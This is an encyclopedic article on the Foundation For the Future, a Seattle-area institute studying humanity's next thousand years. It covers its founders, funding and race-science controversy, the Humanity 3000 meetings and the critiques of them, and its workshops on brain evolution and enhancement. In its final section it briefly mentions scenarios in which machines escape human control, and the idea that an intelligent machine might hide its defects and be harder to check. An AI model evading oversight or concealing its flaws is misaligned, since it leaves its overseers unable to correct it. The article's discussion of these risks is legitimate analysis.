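# Foundation For the Future: Walter Kistler's institute on humanity's long-term future

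## Walter Kistler's foundation, from 1996 to the years after his death

The Foundation For the Future was a private nonprofit institute in Bellevue, Washington, near Seattle. Walter Kistler, a Swiss-born inventor of measuring instruments, and Bob Citron, a space entrepreneur, founded it in 1996 to study humanity's long-term future, by which they meant the next thousand years or more. Kistler supplied the money. Over the following fifteen years, the foundation held meetings of scholars, paid for research, published proceedings and awarded prizes, the largest worth $100,000. The founders expected its endowment to fund it forever. Its latest firmly dated activity is from 2011, and no published account describes what happened to it after Kistler's death in 2015.

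### Kistler and Citron

Kistler was born in Biel, Switzerland, in 1918 and earned a master's degree in physics at ETH Zurich. He became known for his work on sensors. Quartz is piezoelectric, meaning that squeezing a crystal produces an electric charge on its surface in proportion to the force. This makes quartz well suited to measuring pressure, load or acceleration, but the charge is tiny and drains away through an ordinary measuring circuit before anyone can read it. While he headed the instrument laboratory at the Swiss Locomotive and Machine Works in Winterthur, Kistler invented an amplifier that could turn the charge into a readable voltage without draining it.

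In 1951 he moved to the United States and joined Bell Aircraft in Buffalo, New York, where he applied the method to rocket guidance. An accelerometer he developed there later helped steer the Agena rocket. He and several colleagues from Bell then set up the Kistler Instrument Company to manufacture his devices. *In memoriam* (Dale Anderson, 2018), an obituary of one of those colleagues, dates the company's founding to 1955; other accounts say it was founded in 1954 and incorporated in 1957. Some of its sensors flew on the Apollo missions.

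Kistler sold the American company in the late 1960s and moved to Seattle, where he and a partner, Charles Morse, started a second sensor firm in 1974. According to today's Kistler Group, he and Hans Conrad Sonderegger founded the Swiss company in Winterthur in 1959, and Sonderegger's son bought out Kistler's shares only in 2002. Kistler therefore still owned part of that company when he endowed the institute in 1996, after four decades of making instruments. There is no record of which of his holdings paid for the endowment.

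Kistler spent much of his later career on rockets. In 1993 he and Citron founded Kistler Aerospace, in nearby Kirkland, to build a launch vehicle that could return from orbit and fly again. The company aimed to cut the cost of reaching space by 80 to 90 percent, according to Kistler's biography as reproduced in SourceWatch's *Walter Kistler*. George Mueller, who had directed NASA's crewed space flight from the Gemini programme through the second Moon landing, was the company's chief executive and "vehicle architect", according to a Missouri S&T biography.

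Citron, fourteen years younger than Kistler, was good at organising other people's scientific work. The Los Angeles Times obituary *Robert A. Citron dies at 79; space visionary* (2012) gives the fullest account of his life. In October 1957, while still an engineering student, he tracked the Soviet satellite Sputnik 1 within 48 hours of its launch. He later set up and ran tracking stations on three continents for the Smithsonian's astrophysical observatory. In 1968 he started the Smithsonian's Center for Short-Lived Phenomena, a network of more than 2,000 correspondents who used Teletype machines to alert scientists to earthquakes, fireballs and fish kills as they happened. A year later a friend pointed out that they could see a solar eclipse for free by selling other people places on the trip. This idea led to an expedition company that is now part of the Earthwatch Institute, which sends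 paying travellers to work with field scientists.

Citron turned to space in the early 1980s, when "everybody laughed at him" for advocating space tourism, his brother recalled. He developed Spacehab, a pressurised module that fitted inside the Space Shuttle's cargo bay, and wanted to carry passengers in it. NASA objected on safety grounds but agreed to use it for scientific experiments, which it flew on more than twenty missions. Citron's company built two modules for $150 million, compared with NASA's estimate of $1.2 billion. Kistler served as a director or chairman of Spacehab, which was one of his business ties to Citron.

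The Los Angeles obituary leaves out the Foundation For the Future. The National Space Society, a membership group for supporters of space settlement, lists it among eight companies and nonprofits that Citron founded or co-founded. The foundation was perhaps so little known that people who knew Citron as a space entrepreneur could write about his life without mentioning it.

### The institute

The most direct account of Kistler's motive comes from a 2013 profile in the Tamkang Times, *未來學大師介紹* (roughly, "introducing the masters of futures studies"). The newspaper belongs to Tamkang University in Taiwan, a centre of futures studies. According to the profile, after Kistler had succeeded in business, he was struck by how far technology reaches into everything, became curious about its effect on human beings, and set up the foundation to study how people could use technology to live better. The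 source is friendly to Kistler, as Tamkang's founder, Clement Chang, was an old acquaintance of his and sat on the foundation's board of advisers.

Citron came to the same subject through his interest in space. In Cascade PBS's *How Isaac Asimov inspired a Seattle space visionary* (2012), Knute Berger, who had worked for him, recalled that the two of them launched a magazine called *Adventure Travel* in 1977. Two years later, it commissioned an article from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov on space travel a century ahead. Asimov argued that civilisation would wither unless humans drew on the resources of more than one planet, and that anyone who wanted to solve Earth's problems first had the order backwards. Berger wrote that Citron was thrilled with the piece. Citron already thought space was part of the answer to humanity's survival, so an institute that asked what would decide that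 survival over a thousand years was a reasonable next step for him.

The foundation's stated mission was to "increase and diffuse knowledge concerning the long-term future of humanity". The wording closely resembles that of James Smithson's bequest, which created the Smithsonian Institution "for the increase and diffusion of knowledge". Citron had worked with the Smithsonian for twenty years, according to the biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's memorial page, *Robert Citron*. The similarity is probably his doing, though no document proves it.

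The foundation's mission covered nearly everything. Its self-description, which the science writer Nelson Lima posted on his blog in August 2008 under the title *The Foundation For The Future*, lists social, genetic, biological, medical, psychological, physiological, cultural, technological and ecological factors that might affect human life "during coming millennia". This long horizon set the foundation apart. Robert Muller, a former assistant secretary-general of the United Nations, mentioned the foundation in a March 1999 letter to Secretary-General Kofi Annan, whose aide Gillian Sorensen (1999) replied on his behalf. Muller called the foundation "newly created", though it was three years old, and singled out the fact that it "looks as far as the year 3000".

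A board of trustees oversaw the work, and a small staff carried it out. *The Evolution of the Human Brain* (2006), the foundation's record of a March 2005 workshop, lists the officers. Kistler held the titles of president and "benefactor", and Citron was executive director. There were two deputy directors: Sesh Velamoor, who ran the programmes, and Donna Hines, who ran the administration. Five more people handled publications, public relations, design and office work.

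The foundation also had a board of eleven advisers and three "advisors emeriti". Several were futurists, who study possible futures for a living by following trends, surveying experts and writing scenarios. Two of them, Joseph Coates and Graham Molitor, ran futurist consulting businesses. Others were scientists with a public following, among them the physicist Michio Kaku, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, the archaeologist Brian Fagan and Donald Johanson, who found the fossil hominid known as Lucy. Muller was on the board, as was Barbara Marx Hubbard of the Foundation for Conscious Evolution, who was also interested in spiritual matters. The biologist E. O. Wilson and the Nobel laureate Christian de Duve had become emeriti by 2006. It is hard to tell how much any of the advisers did. The staff thanked them for guidance in planning the workshops, but Kistler and Velamoor picked the participants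 themselves for at least the 2005 meeting.

Meetings were the core of the programme. The best known were those of Humanity 3000, a series of invited seminars and symposia that began in 1999. A second programme, the Center for Human Evolution, began in 1998. It held small workshops and funded research on how humans evolved and may continue to evolve. The topics it gave scholars in 2005 included germline engineering, which means changing genes in eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. The foundation also ran a student programme and gave annual awards for scientific research, books, science teaching and documentary films. It commissioned a fifteen-minute film, *Cosmic Origins*, from a filmmaker at the Boston public broadcaster WGBH. The film covers where the human species came from and where it may be going, and Citron showed it to visiting scholars before they started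 work.

Outside individuals and organisations could apply for the foundation's research grants if their research bore directly on what affects the quality of life in humanity's long-term future, according to a notice in Times Higher Education. They began with a preliminary application online. No full list of recipients has surfaced, but the amount and recipient of one grant are public. In 2001 the foundation gave $15,000 to Richard Lynn to study whether American birth patterns were dysgenic, according to *Walter P. Kistler Becomes Sole Donor to the Racist Pioneer Fund*, a 2008 article from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group. Dysgenics is the claimed genetic decline of a population in valued traits, said to follow when people with less of those traits have more children. Lynn was a board member of the Pioneer Fund, an American fund created in 1937 to promote eugenics, and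 Kistler personally gave money to the fund.

"The Foundation advocates no causes or positions", its officers wrote at the front of the 2006 volume, and a few pages later they described its stance towards research in the natural and social sciences as neutral. This is credible as a description of the meetings, since the foundation printed full transcripts of the 2005 workshop, including disagreements, and let speakers correct their own remarks before publication. But the foundation still chose the subjects, and Kistler's influence is visible in that choice. The Center for Human Evolution's standing list of questions included what role dysgenics plays in the development of human societies, which presupposes that it plays one. In his preface to the same volume, Kistler complained that "making a science of human beings is a touchy matter in our society".

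Citron defended the foundation to the Southern Poverty Law Center in 2008, saying that Kistler had one vote on the board of trustees and that the other trustees did not let his personal views influence the foundation. The Center concluded that most of the foundation's work, such as seminars on climate change and energy security, had nothing to do with race science, but that Kistler's politics had "leaked" into the programming. Citron also acknowledged that Kistler had brought race scientists to the foundation over the years, so Kistler's influence clearly extended beyond his one vote.

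The foundation's money came from Kistler and was held as an endowment, which an institution invests so that it can live on the returns while trying to keep the capital intact. Opening the 2005 workshop, Citron told the eight scholars that the foundation was there "in perpetuity" because "it has an endowment; it never seeks outside funding". He predicted that in a thousand years, after forty more generations, the foundation would host another group like them to discuss similar issues. The claim of a permanent endowment also appears in the 2008 self-description that Lima copied. Neither Citron nor the self-description gave its size.

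Without outside funders, Kistler's staff could work on questions that no government agency or ordinary donor would have paid for in the 1990s, and they never had to show anyone results. But this also meant that no outside funder had a reason to keep the foundation going or to ask publicly what had happened to it.

### After 2011

The foundation last awarded the Kistler Prize, its largest award, in 2011. Citron died of complications of prostate cancer at his home in Bellevue on January 31, 2012. Kistler was then in his nineties.

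The latest possible sign of the foundation's officers at work is a profile in the Tamkang Times, but it is weak evidence for activity in 2013. The web copy is dated May 21, 2013, and mentions an upcoming visit by Kistler and Velamoor for a conference on futures studies. However, the most recent past event in the profile is the publication of Kistler's book *Reflections on Life* in 2003, so the date may well be when the newspaper put an old issue online.

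Kistler died in November 2015, in Redmond, Washington. The date usually given is November 2, but *Walter Kistler*, in the children's encyclopedia KidzSearch, gives November 5. No newspaper obituary has turned up to settle the day. The year is secure, because Robert Lally's son told Anderson that his father, who had helped found Kistler Instrument, remained close friends with Kistler until Kistler's death in 2015. He said the two still telephoned every few months to talk about technical matters "the way we would talk about sports".

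American charities of this type file public annual tax returns, so there should be a record of what then became of the foundation, but no return under the name Foundation For the Future has turned up. The closest match is Cause IQ's *Kistler Ritso Foundation*, an entry for a different charity that lists "Foundation for the Future" as another name for it. A reader could conclude from this that the institute continues under a new name, holding about $4 million.

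The Kistler Ritso Foundation is probably a separate charity from Kistler's institute. It dates from 1998, two years after Kistler and Citron set up the institute, and the available tax data show no renaming or merger. Cause IQ gives "Foundation for the Future" as one of its alternative names, but the other is "Hellam Varon and Company", the name of an accounting firm. The firm also appears in GrantExec's listing for a separate and nearly empty Kistler-Ritso trust, *Kistler Ritso Foundation C/O Hellam Varon & Company*, where the "C/O" shows that the accountants received the trust's post. "Foundation for the Future" is most likely a care-of address too, from a time when Kistler's institute handled the other family charity's paperwork.

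The Kistler Ritso Foundation does not do the same work either. Its causes are largely Estonian. Baltic Heritage Network's *Sylvia Thompson and Michael Keller Receive Estonia State Decorations* (2016) records that Estonia's ambassador to the United States decorated the foundation's president, Sylvia K. Thompson, and Stanford University's librarian, Michael Keller, in February 2016, a few months after Kistler's death. Keller has since become a trustee of the foundation. According to Intellispect's *Kistler-Ritso Foundation*, it gave away $428,619 in 2023. More than half went to the University of Tartu in Estonia, and nearly all the rest to a sister foundation for Estonian projects and a Stanford travel programme. A children's choir in California received $7,000. None of that year's grants funded anything like the study of the next thousand years.

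People may mistake the Kistler Ritso Foundation's accounts for those of the Foundation For the Future. They show a modest, stable fund. Assets stood at about $4.8 million in 2017 and $5.4 million in 2021, according to GrantExec's *Kistler Ritso Foundation C/O Mari Huff Cpa Pa* (which labels each tax year with the number of the next), and at $4.3 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Kistler Ritso Foundation*. Grants came to less than $30,000 in each of the years between 2017 and 2021 for which GrantExec has data, then rose to between $400,000 and $510,000 a year. In 2022 the fund gave $1,000 to the Pacific Science Center in Seattle, which had been one of the Foundation For the Future's co-operating organisations. The figures show no sudden influx of capital, as there might have been if a large endowment had passed into the fund, but they start two years after Kistler's death in 2015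 and would miss an earlier transfer.

The foundation's entry in Washington State's corporate register is the document most likely to show whether the institute is still active or when it dissolved. None of the published accounts of Kistler or Citron uses it. Until someone consults it, the foundation's legal status, its final assets and the fate of the endowment remain unknown. The silence since 2011 could mean that the foundation dissolved, merged, or stopped giving prizes and holding meetings but survives as a dormant shell that still owns some shares.

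The foundation's publications have fared better than the foundation itself. In 2006 it offered the proceedings of all five Center for Human Evolution workshops as free downloads from its website, with printed copies at cost. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has copies of the site from January 2007 and July 2012. Individual volumes are also stored elsewhere. The record of the 2005 brain workshop, for example, is on a server at the University of California, San Diego, the home university of Ajit Varki, one of the eight scholars Citron had addressed.

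## The Humanity 3000 meetings on the next thousand years

The foundation held the Humanity 3000 meetings to find out what will decide whether humanity still exists in the year 3000, and in what condition. It brought scholars from many fields to Seattle, asked them to name the "critical factors" they considered most important to humanity's long-term survival, and recorded their arguments. The first seminar ran from April 11 to 14, 1999, and the second from September 26 to 29. A larger symposium followed in August 2000.

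The fullest account of all three meetings comes from Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist and futurist who took part. He gives the symposium's dates as August 13 to 26, which is probably a misprint for August 13 to 16, since each seminar had lasted four days, though no other source settles it. Inayatullah was a party to the arguments he describes and calls some of his opponents "closet social Darwinists", so his account is more reliable on what people argued about than on who had the better case.

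### How a meeting worked

Participants in the 2000 symposium answered a six-part questionnaire. The first three parts covered the factors most critical to humanity's survival, where those factors stood and were heading, and the problems and opportunities they raised. In the last three, participants described the potential of their own field over a thousand years, suggested two or three questions to discuss in small groups, and gave a vision of the next thousand years in three to five lines.

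Anthony Judge, who worked on databases of world problems at the Union of International Associations in Brussels, gave one set of answers in *Critical Factors for the Long-term Survival of Humanity* (2000), available on his website, Laetus in Praesens. The first of his seven factors was a way of talking that would let people with fundamental differences work together without pretending to agree. Others included less reliance on simplistic metaphors in policy, an end to the hope that everyone will accept one global plan, and social experiments to match those in science. None of the seven was a technology, a disease or a war. Judge thought these factors were being neglected because governments, businesses and universities need quick successes on tangible problems.

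His vision for the year 3000 was "cognitive innovation", with charters that people could sing. He also complained about the form, saying the organisers had limited him to metaphors from sight and farming by asking what he could "envision" in his "field".

Judge's answers show how loose the idea of a critical factor was. One participant could name overpopulation and another a style of conversation, and both would have answered the question. This looseness kept the organisers from deciding in advance what mattered, but participants later had to compare factors with no common scale.

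At the symposium, participants discussed a limited set of themes in groups, and each group put forward issues for everyone to consider. Artists drew the discussion live. Teachers and students observed, and a dog called Annie attended with her own participant badge. The foundation recorded the formal sessions and had them transcribed for publication. Finally, the participants voted in rounds, cutting six issues to three, then to two, and then choosing one.

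### What the participants argued about

The April 1999 seminar covered space exploration, global ethics and human enhancement, and included a debate over whether evolution is random or directed. According to Inayatullah, most scientists at the meetings held that evolution has no direction, while others replied that people already intervene in it and need to do so well. These positions are compatible because people who alter genes can have a goal even if natural selection has none, but that leaves the question of who should choose the goal. Meng Kin Lim, an aerospace physician from Singapore, drew on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice to argue that social equality must come first in any effort to raise human intelligence.

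Participants in the September seminar had three main debates and resolved none. One was about population and dysgenics, and whether rapid population growth is a problem in itself or a symptom of inequality. Another was whether there is one science or several. Robert Shapiro, who had written books on human genetics and on space, insisted that science is universal and objective, so there can be no feminist, Islamic or Buddhist science. Ziauddin Sardar, a cultural critic and philosopher of science, argued that there are several ways of knowing what is real.

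Sardar's claim concerned the methods civilisations use to answer questions, not only the questions they ask. Shapiro could have agreed that the questions differ, since the same methods could still test the answers. Inayatullah concluded that the disagreement looked impossible to resolve. He gives no case in which two ways of knowing led to different answers about the same thing, and without one it is hard to see what could have changed either man's mind.

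But it had a practical side, because it affected when ethics should enter research. Some participants wanted to keep ethics separate from science and consider it afterwards. Yersu Kim, who had directed UNESCO's project on global ethics, wanted an agreed ethical framework now, because he thought "Saturday night laboratories" would otherwise create the future out of society's sight. Those who favoured global ethics disagreed about where to find it. The historian Howard Didsbury wanted to start from the rules of the world's great religions. The futurist James Dator objected that the past offers no help with new forms of life. A few participants opposed global ethics altogether because they feared it would lead to a world government that took away individual freedoms.

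The third September debate was about whether technology or encounters with "the Other" will matter more in the long run. The Other could be a foreign civilisation, a robot, a clone or an alien. The themes of the August 2000 symposium were global ethics, science and technology, and sustainability. Two speakers there gave the clearest versions of the opposing views.

Michio Kaku, a physicist on the foundation's advisory board, spoke in favour of technology. He expected the revolutions in genetics and artificial intelligence to bring new products, greater wealth, and a global culture and system of government, making the future better for everyone. He said societies could "get on the train" or be left behind for good. The evolutionary theorist Ervin Laszlo answered that humanity's evolution so far had been "extensive", driven by control, conquest and colonisation. He said humanity now needed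 "intensive" evolution, through cooperation and communication with other people and with nature. He thought some of this communication would be extrasensory.

Inayatullah objected that Kaku left no room for alternative futures. That doesn't show that Kaku's forecast was wrong, since a future can be hard to avoid. A stronger objection is that greater wealth does not determine how people who control a powerful technology will treat everyone else, which was Laszlo's concern. But by Inayatullah's account, Laszlo described a welcome change without explaining what would bring it about. Extrasensory communication can't be the explanation, because there is no good evidence for it. Joseph Coates, another of the foundation's advisers, found any discussion of psychic and spiritual consciousness ridiculous, whatever the time frame.

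The sociologist Wendell Bell proposed something more practical, a culture of peace and institutions to support it, with reconciliation starting in families and schoolyards as well as at the United Nations.

The symposium ended with a debate over whether humanity would evolve towards a brighter future or whether imperialism, racism, environmental damage and failures of government would cause a global catastrophe. Inayatullah concluded that the participants were far from agreeing on the critical factors, or even on the right framework for finding them. He listed nine unresolved tensions, including those between global ethics and national rights, and between changing people's consciousness and changing institutions.

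This outcome is less discouraging than it sounds, because the foundation had invited people from what Inayatullah called "the extreme political right to the new left" and from fields with very different standards of evidence. The same level of disagreement among specialists in one subject would have been better evidence about the state of knowledge.

### Judge's case against the vote

It is odd that the symposium tried to choose a single factor by vote when its participants' views were so far apart. Judge criticised the vote soon afterwards in Laetus in Praesens' *Dialogue Challenges towards the Year 3000* (2000). He knew that his hosts came from the space industry, so he compared humanity to a spacecraft and asked, "Who would design a space craft control system by vote?" A crew, he argued, needs all its control systems in working order, including those it isn't using, because it may have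 to improvise.

Judge's example was an issue that one group had proposed about how to take diversity into account. It went forward under a label that, in his view, did not reflect what the group had meant. The participants then removed it by majority vote, even though it was the only issue that dealt with what happens to minority views.

Judge also cited Ashby's law from cybernetics, the study of control systems. The law holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances. Judge argued that if humanity's problems are complex, any consensus useful for managing them has to be complex too, so a single winning factor is too simple.

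Repeated elimination can also remove an issue that most participants prefer to the leading one, a weakness Judge did not discuss. Suppose thirty people have one vote each, and six issues receive 7, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 2 votes. Only three issues survive the first round, so the last one, diversity, is eliminated. But if everyone who voted for another issue ranked diversity second, it would have beaten the leading issue by 23 votes to 7 in a straight contest. A concern that cuts across many fields is especially likely to lose this way, because most specialists will put their own field first. Judge gives no tallies and does not record how many votes each person had, so it is impossible to say whether this happened in Seattle.

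There is still a good case for forcing people to rank. Judge alone named seven factors, and similar lists from a whole symposium would give a foundation little help in choosing what to study next. Ranking also shows what people would give up. The spacecraft comparison is exaggerated, because voting an issue out of a meeting does not shut down any real system, and the foundation still had its transcripts of the earlier discussions. Judge accepted that rooms and microphone time were limited and that the organisers had to narrow the discussion somehow.

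But there is little sign that anyone used the ranking. Neither Judge nor Inayatullah names the factor that ranked first.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, had already used a better method in a 1999–2000 survey of factors drawn from the statements and work of Humanity 3000 participants. According to the project's *2012 State of the Future* (2012), its panel judged how important and plausible each factor was, and how much policy or funding could affect it. Scoring the factors sets priorities without discarding any of them. It also separates a factor's importance from the usefulness of spending money on it, whereas a single vote combines the two.

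Judge's other main complaint was that one meeting could not build on the last. This mattered because the foundation intended to hold symposia for centuries and, by Inayatullah's account, cared less about the results of any one meeting than about the body of knowledge the meetings would build up. Judge praised the foundation for paying to transcribe its sessions, but some participants found the volumes hard to penetrate. The organisers could not turn the good work of the two 1999 seminars into maps to guide the discussion in August 2000, so the symposium benefited little from it.

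The drawings did not solve this problem. Judge admired the use of artists, but participants had little to do with the pictures and did not refer to them during sessions. He wanted software that would record each insight and its links to others, and artists who would then help people see the patterns. He also suggested a database to go with the printed proceedings, an idea already under consideration.

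The Millennium Project's survey is a partial exception to Judge's complaint, since it reused material from the seminars. The participants' written statements were probably the easiest part to reuse because, unlike the transcripts, they were short and addressed a set list of questions.

Judge had started from Kistler's closing remarks at the symposium, which raised the "management" of humanity's response to threats to its survival. The foundation is not known to have replied to Judge. It later held smaller meetings on single subjects, where participants did not have to weigh genetics against global ethics, but it may have made that change for reasons unrelated to Judge. It continued to publish long transcripts.

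### Meetings on a single subject

The programme had included narrower meetings from the start. In the summer of 1999 its "Knowledge Workshops" sponsored a seminar on contact with extraterrestrial intelligence, alongside a scientific conference on life in the universe. Allen Tough of the University of Toronto, a member of the Humanity 3000 organising committee, ran the seminar. Its report is the foundation's *When SETI Succeeds* (SETI stands for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence).

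Tough asked the group to focus on what would happen decades or centuries after a dialogue with another civilisation began. They discussed the effects of receiving practical advice, gaining new insights into major questions, and seeing humanity's place in the universe differently. Foundation For the Future's *Participant Biographies* lists sixteen people, including Citron, the radio astronomer Jill Tarter, the physicist Paul Davies and a landscape painter. Keiko Tokunaga, a Buddhist priest from Hawaii, urged people to prepare for contact by becoming more compassionate and more open to the unfamiliar.

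The thousand-year horizon suited the subject of interstellar communication. Messages between stars can take decades or centuries to arrive, so even a short exchange might outlast everyone who started it.

Accounts of the meetings between 2000 and 2007 are scarce. The next one described in detail is "Energy Challenges: The Next Thousand Years", a three-day conference that ended around April 1, 2007. The futurist David Houle attended as an observer and described it on his blog, Evolution Shift, in *An Amazing Conference on Energy* (2007). The foundation invited fifteen physicists and energy experts, with about as many observers. It asked the experts to consider every possible energy source over the rest of the century, the next few centuries and the next thousand years.

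They did discuss distant possibilities, some of which Houle thought even physicists could barely understand. But according to him, they all agreed that the world must develop renewable energy and adopt it everywhere within this century, or humanity and much of the biosphere would risk extinction. One speaker warned that acidifying oceans might no longer sustain life by 2100. Another calculated that if every country used energy as the United States did, the world would need the resources of three planets.

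Houle was an enthusiastic guest, and he quotes the speakers without naming them or giving their evidence, so his post is better evidence of the conference's mood than of these claims. He later interviewed one speaker, Dennis Bushnell, chief scientist at NASA's Langley Research Center, for Evolution Shift and recalled that Bushnell had stressed the urgency of changing how humanity uses energy.

The following year the foundation worked with UNESCO's Division of Ecological and Earth Sciences on a seminar called "Future of Planet Earth", which brought nineteen scholars from five continents to UNESCO's headquarters in Paris from June 3 to 5, 2008. The seminar was part of the United Nations' International Year of Planet Earth, and participants applied the foundation's old question about critical factors to the planet. The 358-page proceedings contain transcripts of the talks and all the discussions,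 according to *Future of Planet Earth* (2009), a notice from IUPAC, the international chemistry union. The notice mentions no joint conclusion or ranking. The Southern Poverty Law Center also referred to seminars on climate change, but their dates, partners and results are still unclear.

### What a thousand-year view adds and hides

Inayatullah thought the exercise was worthwhile even though most participants doubted that anyone could know what would happen over a thousand years. He argued that a long view makes it easier to ask what matters most. It draws attention more to the survival of the species than to any individual's troubles, and it reveals large patterns in the history of life and civilisations. It may also help people notice that their own way of thinking belongs to a particular period and could pass away.

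He also described three dangers. The further ahead people look, the more their values shape what they expect, so they often present the future they prefer as a scientific judgment of what is probable. They also drift back to current problems, such as overpopulation and the environment. Finally, they look for solutions in the latest discoveries. In 1999 and 2000 these were in genetics and artificial intelligence, which may partly explain why participants were so confident that these fields would be influential for centuries.

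Inayatullah's forecast may be an example of the first danger. He considered four possible structures for the world: a single empire, a single religious order, a world economy of nation-states, or many small self-reliant cultures. He thought no empire or religion was likely to win, nation-states were becoming too porous to last in their present form, and small cultures could survive only under a strong world government. He therefore judged a world government with many small cultures "quite possible" in the very long term. He had spent the meetings arguing against the dominance of any one system, so this result would have appealed to him.

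The energy conference is relevant to the second danger. Citron told its participants that it was the first in ten years of foundation meetings where the discussion kept returning to the next hundred years. Inayatullah had noticed a similar drift towards current problems as early as 2000. This focus on the present is sometimes justified. If a disaster in this century could end human history, people who care about the year 3000 should spend much of their time on this century. Participants who return to the present for that reason, rather than out of habit, should show how the present problem would affect the distant future. Human extinction plainly would affect it, but a few decades of high energy prices might not.

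Inayatullah later wrote a report for the foundation on how to study such distant futures, and turned it into an article. In *Humanity 3000*, Inayatullah (2012) recommended combining several methods and looking as far back as one looks forward, which for the year 3000 means starting at about 1000. He also advised forecasters to watch for changes in how people know the world, since these can overturn the assumptions behind a forecast. Looking back that far should help with the second and third dangers, because it shows how many urgent problems and exciting discoveries later lost their importance. It helps less with the first, because people can read their values into the past as easily as into the future. Inayatullah acknowledged that his approach was still limited by Western frameworks of knowledge, although he had included Indian and feminist perspectives.

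## Future intelligence and dangerous technology in the foundation's work

Discussions of new technology at the Humanity 3000 meetings were mostly about genetics and artificial intelligence. The foundation's own programme on intelligence, the Center for Human Evolution, concentrated on the biology of how the human mind evolved and how people might change it. The fullest treatment of intelligent machines came from a partner, the Millennium Project, which surveyed a panel of experts with the foundation's help and turned their answers into six scenarios for the year 3000. In three of them, machines or artificial life escape human control.

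### Five workshops on the human mind

The Center held five workshops between November 1998 and March 2005, all at the foundation's building in Bellevue. Each brought together six to ten invited scholars. The first two, held three months apart, were on the evolution of human intelligence. A workshop on how evolution works followed in November 1999, and one on cultural evolution in May 2000. The last, on the human brain, came nearly five years later.

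The Foundation For the Future printed the Center's standing questions in the record of the brain workshop. They covered how human intelligence is evolving now, how genes influence intelligence and achievement, and how medical and genetic technologies will affect intelligence in the long run. Another question concerned dysgenics. The list was open-ended but did not mention thinking machines.

Eight scholars attended the brain workshop on March 19 and 20, 2005. They were the neurobiologist William Calvin, the psychologists Steven Pinker and Endel Tulving, the anthropologists Terrence Deacon, Ralph Holloway, Richard Klein and John Tooby, and the physician Ajit Varki. Each had about an hour to present a paper and answer questions. A joint discussion of what brain research means for humanity's long-term future takes up 26 pages of the printed record, more than any individual session.

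The organisers set four questions. They asked the scholars to assess the brain's past, present and future, and listed germline engineering, technological augmentation, "cultural indoctrination" and space colonisation among the things that might shape its future. They also asked what the brain's plasticity, its ability to change with experience, means for the debate over nature and nurture, whether technology would make future brains significantly different, and whether a global "brain protocol" "will/should" emerge to regulate intervention in the brain.

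"Will/should" combines a forecast with a moral question. Governments might need such a protocol and never agree on one, or they might agree on a bad one that made a single idea of a normal brain the standard. The protocol would also need to define intervention, because teaching, medicines and implants all change the brain. If the rules covered cultural indoctrination, they would apply to schools and churches, which few governments would accept. Rules limited to surgery, implants and inherited genetic changes would be easier to write, but they would leave out some of the most effective ways of manipulating people.

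In his preface to the proceedings, Kistler described the cortex as largely a store of knowledge and the limbic system, a set of structures deeper in the brain, as the source of emotions, drives and motivation. This division is too simple, since the cortex also takes part in emotion and motivation. But he was right that how much a mind knows is separate from what it wants, and that people planning the future of the species need to understand both. The distinction also matters for any attempt to improve the mind.

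### Genetic enhancement, artificial intelligence and Judge's objection

Participants in Humanity 3000 made bolder claims about changing the mind. Leroy Hood, a geneticist, told the September 1999 seminar that the world was in the middle of the grandest revolution in human history. By Inayatullah's account, Hood expected that within a generation people would move from preventing genetic disease to enhancing human beings and then recreating them. A generation later, gene therapy can treat some inherited diseases, but doctors do not routinely alter the genes of healthy people to improve them.

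Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine, technology and society at UCLA, thought humanity was beginning to "seize control of our own evolution" through germline engineering. Some people objected that the human genome is too complex to manipulate safely, and Stock answered that better computers would let scientists manage the complexity. Inayatullah was unconvinced, arguing that experiments on life always have side effects and that intelligence depends on many genes, together with culture and access to wealth.

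Stock's answer deals with only part of the problem. Computers can find patterns across thousands of genes, but they need data, and the effects of a new combination of genes may not show until the child who carries it has grown old. By then, that person may have children and grandchildren. A doctor can stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be harmful, but a harmful germline change may already have spread through a family by the time it is discovered.

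*Millennium 3000 Scenarios* (Gordon and Glenn, 2000) describes how this might happen. In "Still Alive at 3000", its most hopeful scenario about human enhancement, parents take their children to countries that have legalised treatments to raise intelligence. Other countries then give way and allow the treatments too, but require doctors to check genes that influence compassion at the same time. Intelligence and compassion both increase, but unforeseen diseases and genetic weaknesses pass to later generations, and saboteurs spread genetic errors. The story shows why the brain workshop asked about a global protocol, since a few permissive countries could make bans elsewhere ineffective.

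Participants said less about artificial intelligence, at least in Inayatullah's account. James Dator asked how long it would be before AI programs made judicial decisions. Inayatullah also quoted Doyne Farmer of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre, on the artificial beings that might succeed humanity. Farmer wrote that if people failed as creators, their successors might be "cold and malevolent", but that if they succeeded, those beings could be far wiser than humans. He did not explain in the quoted passage what success would require.

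Anthony Judge objected to this interest in intelligence in his comments on the August 2000 symposium, published on Laetus in Praesens. He argued that high intelligence does not make people good at managing problems that cut across many fields. He wrote that members of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, are not known for this skill, and that even the Santa Fe Institute had produced no credible proposals for solving the planet's crises. He expected artificial intelligence to have the same limitation until people better understood what such management requires.

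Judge's examples are weak. Mensa selects people for their test scores and gives them no power, and a good proposal can fail because governments reject it. His better point was that a highly intelligent mind may be good at hiding its own defects, including from itself. If so, greater intelligence could make an enhanced human or a machine harder to check as well as more capable.

Judge observed that groups have no equivalent of IQ, so it is hard to tell when intelligent people are acting stupidly as a group. He suggested that the Center for Human Evolution add collective intelligence to its programme, but its next workshop, in 2005, was about the brain.

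### How the Millennium 3000 study ranked the future

The Millennium Project's Millennium 3000 study surveyed a wider range of people about a wider range of dangers in 1999–2000. *Millennium Project's draft scenarios for the next 1000 years* (Glenn, 2000) described the panel, which the foundation helped choose, as 100 "advanced thinkers" from around the world. Probably fewer than half of them completed the first questionnaire, since most of the published averages could have come from whole-number scores given by between 39 and 46 people.

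Answers to the first round were due by September 1, 1999, and the results went to the second Humanity 3000 seminar later that month. The questionnaire, which appears in The Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012), listed 19 factors. Panellists scored each one from 1 to 5 in three ways:

- plausibility, from almost impossible to absolutely certain within a thousand years;
- importance to the human condition if the factor did occur, from trivial to overwhelming;
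- how far policy or funding could change its course, from not at all to entirely.

The project averaged the scores for each question and multiplied the three averages to get an index, which could range from 1 to 125. These are the results for seven of the factors:

| Factor | Plausibility | Importance | Effect of policy | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
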